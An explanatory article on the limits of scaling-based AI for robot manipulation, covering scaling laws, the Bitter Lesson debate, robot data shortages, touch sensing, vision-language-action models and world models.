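# Limits of scaling-based AI and the case for specialised modules in robotics

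## Scaling, robot control and specialised modules explained

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by increasing its training data, its size or the computing power used to train it. Scaling accounts for much of the progress since 2020 in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Robot engineers have traditionally divided a robot's work among specialised modules, each with one job, such as estimating depth, planning a path or checking a grasp. Since about 2023, several laboratories have tried to apply scaling to robots. Researchers disagree about how much it can achieve there and whether robots will still need specialised modules.

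The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control simulated robot arms without fine-tuning. On RoboDojo, a public benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks, Astra scored higher than all 40 ranked robot policies. (A policy is the program or network that turns what a robot senses into its next action.) But Astra still failed in more than three out of four attempts, so the result did not settle the disagreement.

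### How a language model learns

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that it predicts each next token better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester checks how probable it rated the fourth. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every token in the test text, and averages the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. The penalty for a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave one tenth, and zero if it was certain and correct.

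Developers then post-train the model, first by showing it worked examples and then by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss measures only the raw pretrained model, while the reinforcement stage teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The finished model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it information and acts on its output. On a robot, the harness supplies camera images and turns the model's output into commands.

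### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance, usually the loss, from data, model size or computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is whichever quantity the developer increases, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. In language models $\alpha$ tends to be small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their exponent for computing power was 0.050, which, if the trend held, would mean that halving the loss requires about a million times as much computing power. Their formula has no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten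 at some point before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave model size $N$ and training tokens $D$ separate terms and added the floor. Their formula became famous under the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla. The published numbers were wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered when they reconstructed the data from a chart: the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

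$$L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658} + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478}$$

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.97. Doubling both quantities takes roughly four times the computing power and reduces the loss to about 1.94. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 22 per cent, but the total falls only slightly because most of it is the floor.

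The episode is a warning about extrapolation. The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. Even the corrected ratio only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The computation needed to run a model matters even more on a robot, which must choose its next movement without delay.

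In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own program code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. For the earlier period, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. The sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. The chart also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against computing power, because dates alone cannot separate the effect of larger training runs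 from that of better methods. The figures are still strong evidence against the view, common in 2025, that pretraining had stopped producing gains, but they don't measure robot skills such as gripping a cup.

### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known case for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post published on 13 March 2019 by Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge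 of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton argued that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and a method that could use more computation overtook it. He advised researchers to build in only search and learning, the methods that let a machine make its own discoveries, and to leave out what people have already discovered.

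Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, answered six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The image-recognition networks of the time succeeded partly because people had designed their front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also chose the network's architecture and assembled and labelled the training set, and Brooks called ignoring that work "sleight of hand". He also pointed out that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. He concluded that researchers should compare all the resources each solution needs, including the human design work.

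Later results support both Sutton and Brooks. From 2020 onwards, image networks called vision transformers performed well without most of the structure that Brooks had praised, as Sutton's argument would suggest, but they needed much larger training sets, as Brooks's would. It is less clear whether Sutton's examples apply to robotics at all. A Go program can easily play itself millions of times, while a robot that learns by dropping cups needs cups, time and people to clean up. The resulting shortage of robot data is central to the arguments against relying on scaled text models.

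Moravec's paradox is another, older reason to expect trouble. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but can hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless despite being intricate, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and less refined. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has replied that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on and cannot predict which will prove hard. Even if Moravec is right about the difficulty of perception and movement, it does not follow that a learned system cannot acquire these skills, or that a hand-written one will.

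### "Put the cup in the sink"

When a classical robot arm receives this command, a perception module uses camera and depth images to find the cup, estimate its pose (position and orientation) and map the obstacles. A task planner then breaks the command into steps: approach, grasp, lift, carry, release. For each step, a routine called inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would bring the gripper to the right place, and a motion planner searches for a path that avoids the tap. Finally, a controller compares the measured joint angles with the planned ones and corrects the motors, often around 1,000 times a second on a modern arm.

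Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI began building in 1966, already worked broadly in this way. Because the modules exchange explicit quantities, faults are easier to trace. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the cup, an engineer can check the pose estimate first. The design is also brittle, because an error in one module affects the modules that depend on it. If a clear glass confuses the depth camera, for example, the planner will plan a path to the wrong spot even when the planner itself works correctly.

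Brooks, the best-known robotics critic of scaling, was also an early critic of this design. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) and "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991), he attacked the idea behind classical planning that a robot should first build a central model of its surroundings and then reason over it in symbols. "The world is its own best model", he wrote. His group at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer made the robot avoid obstacles, while another made it wander or explore.

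A vision-language-action model, or VLA, handles the command differently. Its developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it further on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task, usually with a person steering the robot. The network receives the current camera images and the words "put the cup in the sink", and it outputs the next small movement of the arm and gripper, or a short run of movements. Then it receives new images and repeats the process. The network has no separate cup detector or list of obstacles. If the cup slips, the next image shows it and the next movement can correct for it, if training has prepared the network for something similar. Engineers call such a system end-to-end when they train it as one piece from sensor input to action, with no hand-designed stages in between.

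Language models output tokens, but robot arms are controlled with numbers, so a VLA has to convert one into the other. The simplest way is to divide each dimension of movement into small intervals and treat each interval as a token. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this leaves the language model's output stage unchanged but is slow and handles fast, dexterous motion poorly. Other VLAs generate movements by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in several passes. The repeated passes add computation, but diffusion can represent several different good movements. This matters when an arm can pass a plate on either side, because a network that averages the two paths will make the arm hit the plate.

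### Fast policies and slow planners

Large models are slow by the standards of motor control. The largest version of RT-2, a VLA that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, produced only one to three actions a second. Many designers therefore split the work between two networks, called System 1 and System 2 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking. System 2 is a large vision-language model that interprets the scene and decides what should happen next. System 1 is a smaller, faster policy that moves the arm. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says this lets the large model guide the fast one without slowing it down. In Figure AI's Helix system, the fast policy runs at 200 Hz, according to Zhang and colleagues. Like nearly every VLA, Helix still relies on ordinary motor controllers below the policy.

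Depending on the design, the slow part sends the fast network either an instruction that a person can read, such as "lift the cup clear of the rack", or a string of numbers that only the fast network can use. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025) also describes a design in which the slow part proposes several movements and a learned scorer rates them.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) attached four different action stages, including a two-system one, to the same strong vision-language model and found the more complex ones unnecessary, so the split is not a general rule in robotics. The psychological labels can also mislead. In a robot, they refer to a division of labour and a difference in speed, and they are not evidence that the machine thinks as people do.

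### Specialised does not mean hand-written

A specialised module has one job, and its rules can be learned or written by a person. Much of the argument about modules goes wrong by confusing "specialised" with "hand-written". A network that estimates depth from a single photograph is a learned module, while inverse kinematics is usually hand-written. The fast half of a two-system VLA is also learned, and its developers may train it together with the slow half.

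The distinction matters because Sutton's history is a case against building human knowledge into machines. That case is strong against a hand-written rule for grasping mugs by the handle, but much weaker against a grasping network trained on millions of attempts. The usual engineering argument for modules applies to both. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a seminar abstract for Penn Engineering, Goldberg (2025) stresses that engineers can test, repair or replace each module independently. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, had hand-written methods from geometry and physics in mind, but the point also holds for a learned depth estimator.

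### Three claims that people run together

Critics of scaling in robotics may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- **Scaling will stop helping.** This is a claim about the shape of a curve. It predicts that more data, size or computing will bring little or no further improvement. For text and code, the OpenAI figures count against it. For physical skill, only measurements on robots can decide.
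- **Scaling helps, but is too slow or too costly for robots.** Goldberg holds this view. He accepts that Sutton's trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots and asks "when?" Brooks's demand for total cost belongs here as well. The claim depends on prices and rates of data collection, so it can be true now and false in ten years.
- **A scaled model still needs other components around it.** This could remain true however well scaling works. In the RoboDojo test GPT-6 Astra chose every motion target itself, an arrangement known as direct control, but ordinary software rejected invalid targets, planned the joint paths and executed them at 25 Hz.

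The claim about components has a weak and a strong form. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form, since motors need controllers. The strong form, which experiments can test, is that a general-purpose model will do better with a learned robot policy or a verifier (a separate program that checks whether a proposed plan is correct) than it does alone. If a model fails to push a plug into a socket, the failure fits all three claims equally well. It also fits the possibility that next year's model will succeed, so a critic cannot use it as proof that scaling has run out.

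### What each kind of evidence can establish

Arguments from principle can show that a training method leaves something out, such as the feel of contact, but not how much the gap matters in practice or whether engineers will find a way around it. Brooks's point about image networks was sound in 2019, but researchers then made up for the missing structure with data.

Controlled experiments isolate causes better because the experimenter can keep the robot and task fixed and change only the model or module. But their results quickly go out of date. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 completed 0.88 per cent of its RoboDojo attempts, while GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48 per cent. A conclusion about general-purpose models based only on GPT-5.5 would have been reasonable, but wrong within one generation. Simulation adds further doubt because small errors in modelled friction or contact can lead it to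 mispredict whether a real object will stay in the gripper.

Records of robots in service capture rare events, running costs and how often a person has to step in, all of which laboratory tests miss. However, they do not explain well why a robot succeeds. For example, a driverless taxi combines learned networks, conventional engineering, a chosen service area and remote assistance (help from a person at a distance), and a good safety record does not show which of these is responsible for it.

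We can judge a dated forecast only once the date has passed. Even then, the forecaster can be right about the year for the wrong reason. Companies also have investors to consider when they announce a date. Expert surveys record what a particular group believed in a particular month. They are useful for measuring disagreement, but the answers change with the wording of the question, and experts who read the same papers can make the same mistake.

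## Arguments that scaling text models will not give robots physical skill

Critics who argue from principle say that internet text and images lack things a robot needs. Goldberg notes that very few recordings pair a robot's movements with the commands that produced them. Brooks argues that robots need touch, which most robot datasets leave out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sutton both hold that a model trained to continue text does not learn what its own actions will cause. All four critics rely partly on testable premises, which several experiments have begun to test since late 2025.

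### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. He gave the same figure for text alone in an interview published by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

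A year has 8,760 hours, which makes 100,000 years about 876 million hours. The largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of, recorded while people steered robots by remote control, held about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would arrive in 100,000 years. The argument has three premises:

- A general-purpose robot needs at least as much robot data as a language model needs text.
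- The data must combine video with motor commands, and the internet does not contain such data.
- People collect it slowly, because eight hours of steering a robot yields only eight hours of data.

Goldberg's total of 876 million hours holds up. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) estimated that reading the training data of a model trained on trillions of tokens would take 100 million hours, assuming 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. That corresponds to about 2.3 trillion tokens. At the same reading speed, Goldberg's figure corresponds to about 20 trillion, so the two estimates differ mainly in the assumed size of the training set.

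Robot datasets have grown since Goldberg wrote. Sawtell-Rickson mentions an Nvidia robot model trained on 40,000 hours of data. The table shows how far datasets of several sizes fall short of Goldberg's total.

| Robot data (hours) | Years of non-stop recording | How many times larger Goldberg's total is |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 2.3 | 43,800 |
| 100,000 | 11.4 | 8,760 |
| 500,000 | 57 | 1,752 |

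Even half a million hours leaves a gap of more than three orders of magnitude. But collecting 100,000 years of data would take 100,000 years only if the rate stayed at one year of data per year, and there is little reason to expect that. The total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year if the yearly amount doubled every year, and in the sixth if it grew tenfold every year.

### Reading time and robot time are different units

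The premise that a robot needs as much data as a language model is the weakest of the three, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot operation are not equivalent amounts of data, and nobody has measured how to convert one to the other. At Sawtell-Rickson's speed, an hour of reading is about 23,400 tokens. The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, counts one useful token per camera frame and ten frames a second, which gives 36,000 tokens an hour. He notes that each image produces at least hundreds of tokens, but he treats most of them as redundant. Counting a hundred per frame would make an hour of robot data equal to about 150 hours of reading.

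Paxton also tried to calculate how quickly a company could close the gap. His target was 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's Llama 2 language model. One robot running without a break would need about 6,300 years. He multiplied by ten to allow for idle and uninformative time, rounded up to 70,000 robot-years, and then divided the work among 1,000 robots. He also assumed ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for every year of robot data:

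$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

This is too generous even on his own assumptions. One robot-year with ten simulated years and ten video years makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the calculation should give about 3.3 years. That is still far from 100,000, and Paxton puts the cost at around a billion dollars. He acknowledges the main uncertainty, which is that simulation and human video may not be able to replace robot data at these ratios if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

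Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence gives a much smaller estimate of the gap. He compared his company's robot data with the datasets used for multimodal models and found a difference of one to two orders of magnitude, according to *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* by the investment firm Wing VC. The company's first large policy, π0, used roughly 10,000 hours of data, so the target would be between 100,000 and one million hours. Wing VC adds that robot data takes up many bytes but carries little information, since a gripper slowly approaching a cup looks much the same from frame to frame. Both Levine and Goldberg have a commercial interest in the question, since Levine's company trains large robot models and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells the kind of system he recommends.

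The comparison with text also leaves out transfer. A policy that starts from a vision-language model has already learned what a cup and a sink look like, and it may need robot data only for the movements. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports a test of this idea on household tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, including using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company fine-tuned its π0.6 policy on new demonstrations, under nine hours for most tasks, and the resulting policies succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model with no earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks after fine-tuning. Its average progress through a task was 9 per cent, against 72 per cent for the policies built on π0.6.

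The experiment counts against the idea that every new skill needs an enormous dataset. It also supports Goldberg's premise that web data is not enough, because the same fine-tuning achieved nothing without prior robot data. Physical Intelligence attributes this to people not writing down how to move an arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because everyone already knows how and partly because they cannot put it into words.

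GPT-6 Astra's RoboDojo score complicates that explanation. Astra had no robot fine-tuning, so a general-purpose model can acquire some usable manipulation skill without a large robot dataset. The tasks and robots differed from Physical Intelligence's, so the success rates are not comparable. To find out how much robot data a robot needs, researchers have to vary the amount of robot data and the strength of the starting model separately, then measure success on tasks and in rooms that were not in the training set. Researchers have now run experiments of this kind with datasets far larger than the one Goldberg had in mind.

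### Four ways to collect more

Goldberg's editorial considers four sources of robot data. The most direct is teleoperation, which he compares to puppetry. A person repeatedly steers the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while the system records video and the position of every joint. The data is accurate and includes the motor commands, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of hours.

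Simulation is much cheaper. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. But Columbia Engineering reported in 2023 that a robot hand had learned complex manipulation in simulation, using only touch and its joint positions, and had completed about a year of practice in a few hours. Paxton cites work that combined ten real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones. Simulation can evidently teach some manipulation skills, but it is not yet clear how many kinds of contact it can represent accurately enough.

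Goldberg puts the video on YouTube at about 35,000 years, but argues that computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Li describes a partial way around this, in which models compare two consecutive frames, estimate what changed, and use that estimate in place of the missing action. LAPA, which learned from raw video in this way, outperformed a leading vision-language-action model. Physical Intelligence also found in December 2025 that policies became able to learn from human video as the models grew. If that holds more widely, the premise that training data must contain motor commands is too strict, although a robot still needs some data from its own body to connect the estimated actions to its motors.

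Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots doing commercial work. Most industrial robots repeat the same weld or spray pattern, and little of their data is saved. He would start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, such as sorting parcels. Engineers would make the robot reliable enough to sell by combining learned components with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering (inverse kinematics, motion planning, filters that clean up noisy measurements, and feedback controllers). The robot would then collect data as it worked, improve, and move on to related tasks, a cycle Goldberg calls a data flywheel.

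Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics. Its machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and people help out, but in four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data. The company used this data to extend its robots' work from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg also cites the driverless-taxi company Waymo, though he says he has only been told that it combines methods this way.

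The flywheel collects data slowly. Ambi gathered 22 years of data in four years, and at that pace it would need about 18,000 years to reach Goldberg's total. The data is also narrow. Goldberg himself says that a general-purpose robot needs variety in tasks, objects and surroundings, and Paxton doubts that industrial sites can supply it. The flywheel does offer a way to fund data collection, because customers pay for the robot's work while it records. To test whether skill at sorting parcels speeds up learning to load a dishwasher, engineers could train one policy with the parcel data and another without it.

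Goldberg's case for engineering is thus about order, with engineered systems coming first and purely learned ones later. In the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he predicts steady progress from one application to the next, with no sudden leap like the arrival of ChatGPT.

### "Data will solve robotics": the 2025 debate

In May 2025 the robotics conference ICRA ended with an Oxford-style debate on this question, moderated by Goldberg. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a written version, *Data will solve robotics and automation*, in the same issue of *Science Robotics* as Goldberg's editorial. Speakers argued for assigned sides, then moved towards their own opinions. Grassmann (2025) reports in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that those opinions were fairly close together and that all six speakers respected hybrid approaches.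 The debate is therefore useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of how many roboticists hold each view.

Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued in favour of data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that they break down outside those settings. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how her laboratory records volunteers chopping vegetables and pouring liquids, using sensors to track joint movement, gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake presented a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers used to code by hand. Garg said that for complex tasks experiments must come before theory, because researchers who try to model every constraint first will never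 get started.

Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued the other side. Billard said that another example helps only if it contains new information, so collecting more of the same is wasteful. Kaelbling described intelligence as a mixture of prior knowledge and data and asked what the right proportion is. She also warned that systems without explicit models may work "until they suddenly don't", which matters most where a failure could injure someone. Park objected to the energy, water and labour that large models require. He added that a system handling more than 99 per cent of cases can still fail disastrously in the rest, as driverless cars show.

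These objections concern cost and safety more than whether learning will work. Kaelbling and Park could be right even if robots keep improving with every additional hour of data. Tedrake's apple example is evidence that robustness can grow with data, but only for tasks that someone has demonstrated. The two sides also overlap in practice, because synthetic data, which an audience member asked about, comes from a simulator, and a simulator is itself a physical model written by people.

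In the 2025 debate, even the speakers who argued for scaling data wanted to scale robot data, not text models. Tedrake said that applying pretrained language models directly to robots was not enough and that robots needed sensors for force and touch. Rus doubted that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, suited robots at all. Astra's result came more than a year later and casts some doubt on their shared assumption that text models would not be enough.

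Paxton, who used to favour planning with separate modules, sided with data after the debate. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he predicts that data will solve robotics "eventually". He still expects robots to have modules, but thinks developers will train them end to end and divide them according to the data available.

### Brooks on touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that humanoid-robot companies are collecting the wrong kind of data and that more of it would not be enough. Figure AI and Tesla had both announced plans to train their robots on video of people using their hands. Brooks replies that human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record.

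Brooks starts from the three great successes of end-to-end learning: speech, images and language. He argues that in each field engineers first built a front end to prepare the raw signal. Speech systems typically sample the microphone about 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that help identify consonants, cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who needed to know how far they could compress a voice before a listener stopped understanding it. Image systems restore the grid of pixels. Research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys inspired their front end, which Brooks had already pointed to in 2019. Language models split text into about 50,000 kinds of token and turn each into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3.

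People learned from sound recording, photography and writing which parts of a signal someone needs to understand it at another time and place. Brooks says there is no similarly established way to capture, store, send and play back touch. He concludes that companies do not yet know what input a learning system for dexterity should take.

The historical premise is only partly right. Brooks acknowledges that algorithms, rather than engineers, choose a language model's tokens and learn the numbers that represent them. Vision transformers also show that enough data can sometimes replace an engineered front end. The argument then depends on a shortage of data, as Goldberg's does, because large sets of touch data are even scarcer than other robot data.

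Some front ends for touch already exist. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences interviewed the vision researcher Edward Adelson about GelSight, a soft robot finger with a camera inside that photographs the skin as it deforms. This turns touch into pictures that a computer can store and a vision network can process. The Columbia hand also learned from touch. Laboratories can record touch, but they do not yet have a cheap, durable and widely used sensor to collect touch data on a large scale.

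Brooks's evidence about people is stronger. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, struggles to turn one between her fingers and takes about four times as long. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so she had lost only part of her sense of touch.

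The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and tension.

This evidence shows how people handle small objects, but not that a robot must do it the same way. The woman with numb fingers did eventually light the match. But she had spent a lifetime learning with working fingertips, and a robot trained only on video would never have had touch to learn from.

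Brooks also thinks that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. The robots learn policies that react to current sensor readings. Based on personal experience and research into human touch, he hypothesises that people often follow a plan with several stages instead, using touch to adjust it as they go. A robot with a slow planner and a fast policy already has a structure somewhat like this, but the fast policy often doesn't use touch.

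### Can cameras stand in for touch?

Holson's challenge tasks became an unplanned test of the essay. Brooks, who works with Holson at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, had cited the list to illustrate how far humanoids were from human dexterity. Within months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he had expected key insertion and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, which Physical Intelligence's robots lacked.

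The robots had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes, its rubber pads and the object visibly deform, and a network can learn to judge the force from the deformation. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the cameras show the knife pressing into the bread. Holson said this worked far better than he had expected, and he shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

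The result refutes the strongest reading of Brooks's argument, that visual data cannot teach a robot tasks in which force matters. It doesn't show that cameras are enough for reliable work. The policies failed almost half the time on average, and Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He says each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. The robots also used simple grippers, while Brooks is concerned with hands that can shift several small objects at once or find objects that are out of sight. The company's gripper could not do two of Holson's hardest tasks, hanging up an inside-out dress shirt and peeling an orange, without a change or a tool, for reasons unrelated to touch sensing.

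In January 2026 Brooks remained confident, for at least the next ten years, that companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. But he conceded that his further argument, that learning might not be the right approach at all, "may not hold up". He also said that learning had failed to speed up progress in hands with jointed fingers, while suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles.

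A fair test of the touch premise would compare the same robot on the same tasks, with and without touch sensors, after the same number of training hours. It should include tasks in which the camera can see the contact, such as spreading butter, and tasks in which it cannot, such as finding a key in a pocket. If Brooks is right, touch should give a large advantage, especially in the hidden tasks. If the robot did equally well with cameras alone even in those tasks, his claim that robots need touch data would be wrong. Researchers have begun to make such comparisons in trials with tactile input.

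### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's objection would remain even if robots had plenty of data and sensitive fingers, because it concerns what a model learns to predict. He set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) presents its main ideas and begins by noting that society still lacked fully self-driving cars, domestic robots, and assistants that learn reliable world models, reason and plan complicated sequences of actions. A world model here predicts how a scene will change, usually as a result of an action.

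LeCun argues that to act well in a new situation, a machine has to predict what its possible actions would do. Text describes physical events only roughly, so the machine must learn to do this mostly from sensory data, such as video. But video contains many details that nobody could predict, such as the exact ripples when a cup drops into the sink, and a model that tries to predict every pixel will waste computation on them. LeCun therefore proposes that the model predict a compressed description of the next scene, which keeps the position of the cup and discards the ripples.

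He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current observation $x$ into a description $s_x$, and another turns a later observation $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then tries to get from one description to the other:

$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for what the present scene does not determine, such as which way the cup will tip, and $D$ measures the distance between the prediction and what happened. The result $E$, called the energy, is low when $y$ is a plausible continuation of $x$. Training must prevent the encoders from giving every scene the same description, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. For a robot, the predictor also receives a proposed action. A planner can then compare many actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The hierarchical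 version, H-JEPA, stacks these predictors so that higher levels forecast further ahead in less detail.

LeCun's 2022 proposal is a case for specialised modules, with separate ones for perception, prediction, evaluating outcomes and choosing actions. Most of them learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. Work on the design continues. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) cites LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained end to end from pixels, which LeCun published with Lucas Maes and others the same year.

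The premise that text contains too little physics is plausible, and Physical Intelligence's failed baseline supports it. But it applies less well to current general-purpose models, which also learn from images. Some of them may form an internal model of physical events without a separate module. Astra had no dedicated world model in its RoboDojo control loop, so some manipulation does not require one. But Astra also failed many times, and a dedicated world model might help.

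Critics of scaling disagree about world models. Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model, thinks world models are a reasonable goal but complains that their promoters all mean different things by the term. In his January 2026 review, he mocked plans to learn world models from video games, because a game already contains a hand-coded model of its world and a small physics engine. This criticism is fair if developers want only the rules of one game, but weaker if they want a method that also works on real video, which has no source code to consult.

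World models could also ease Goldberg's shortage, though not end it, because they can learn much about how objects behave from video without motor commands. To predict what its own gripper will do to a wet plate, a robot still needs examples of actions and their results, and video alone is a poor guide to friction. Experiments that give each method the same data and computing power are needed to show whether predicting compressed descriptions works better than predicting pixels or actions. Besides predicting accurately, a world model has to let the robot complete more tasks by planning with it than by acting without it.

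### Sutton on goals and experience

Sutton's criticism surprised readers who had taken *The Bitter Lesson* as an endorsement of large language models. He explained his position in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, names Sutton among the prominent researchers whose doubts helped change the mood in 2025.

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in the world. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what a person would write next, rather than what will happen after an action. Its predictions have no effects in the world that could show whether they were right. Once in use, the model does not ordinarily learn from the results of what it does. Sutton therefore regards human text as another form of built-in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake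 systems that imitate people, just as learned methods overtook hand-written ones.

If Sutton is right, the problem extends well beyond text. A VLA trained on demonstrations also imitates people, even if it learns from a million hours of teleoperation. Goldberg's preferred dataset would not meet his objection unless robots also learned from the outcomes of their own attempts.

One reply is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a language model a goal, at least in a limited sense. Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning to make its policies faster and more reliable, although it did not do so for Holson's tasks. Imitation may also be a good way to begin. A robot that starts with random movements could drop many cups before it held one by chance. A robot that has first copied people will succeed often enough to learn by comparing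 its successes with its failures.

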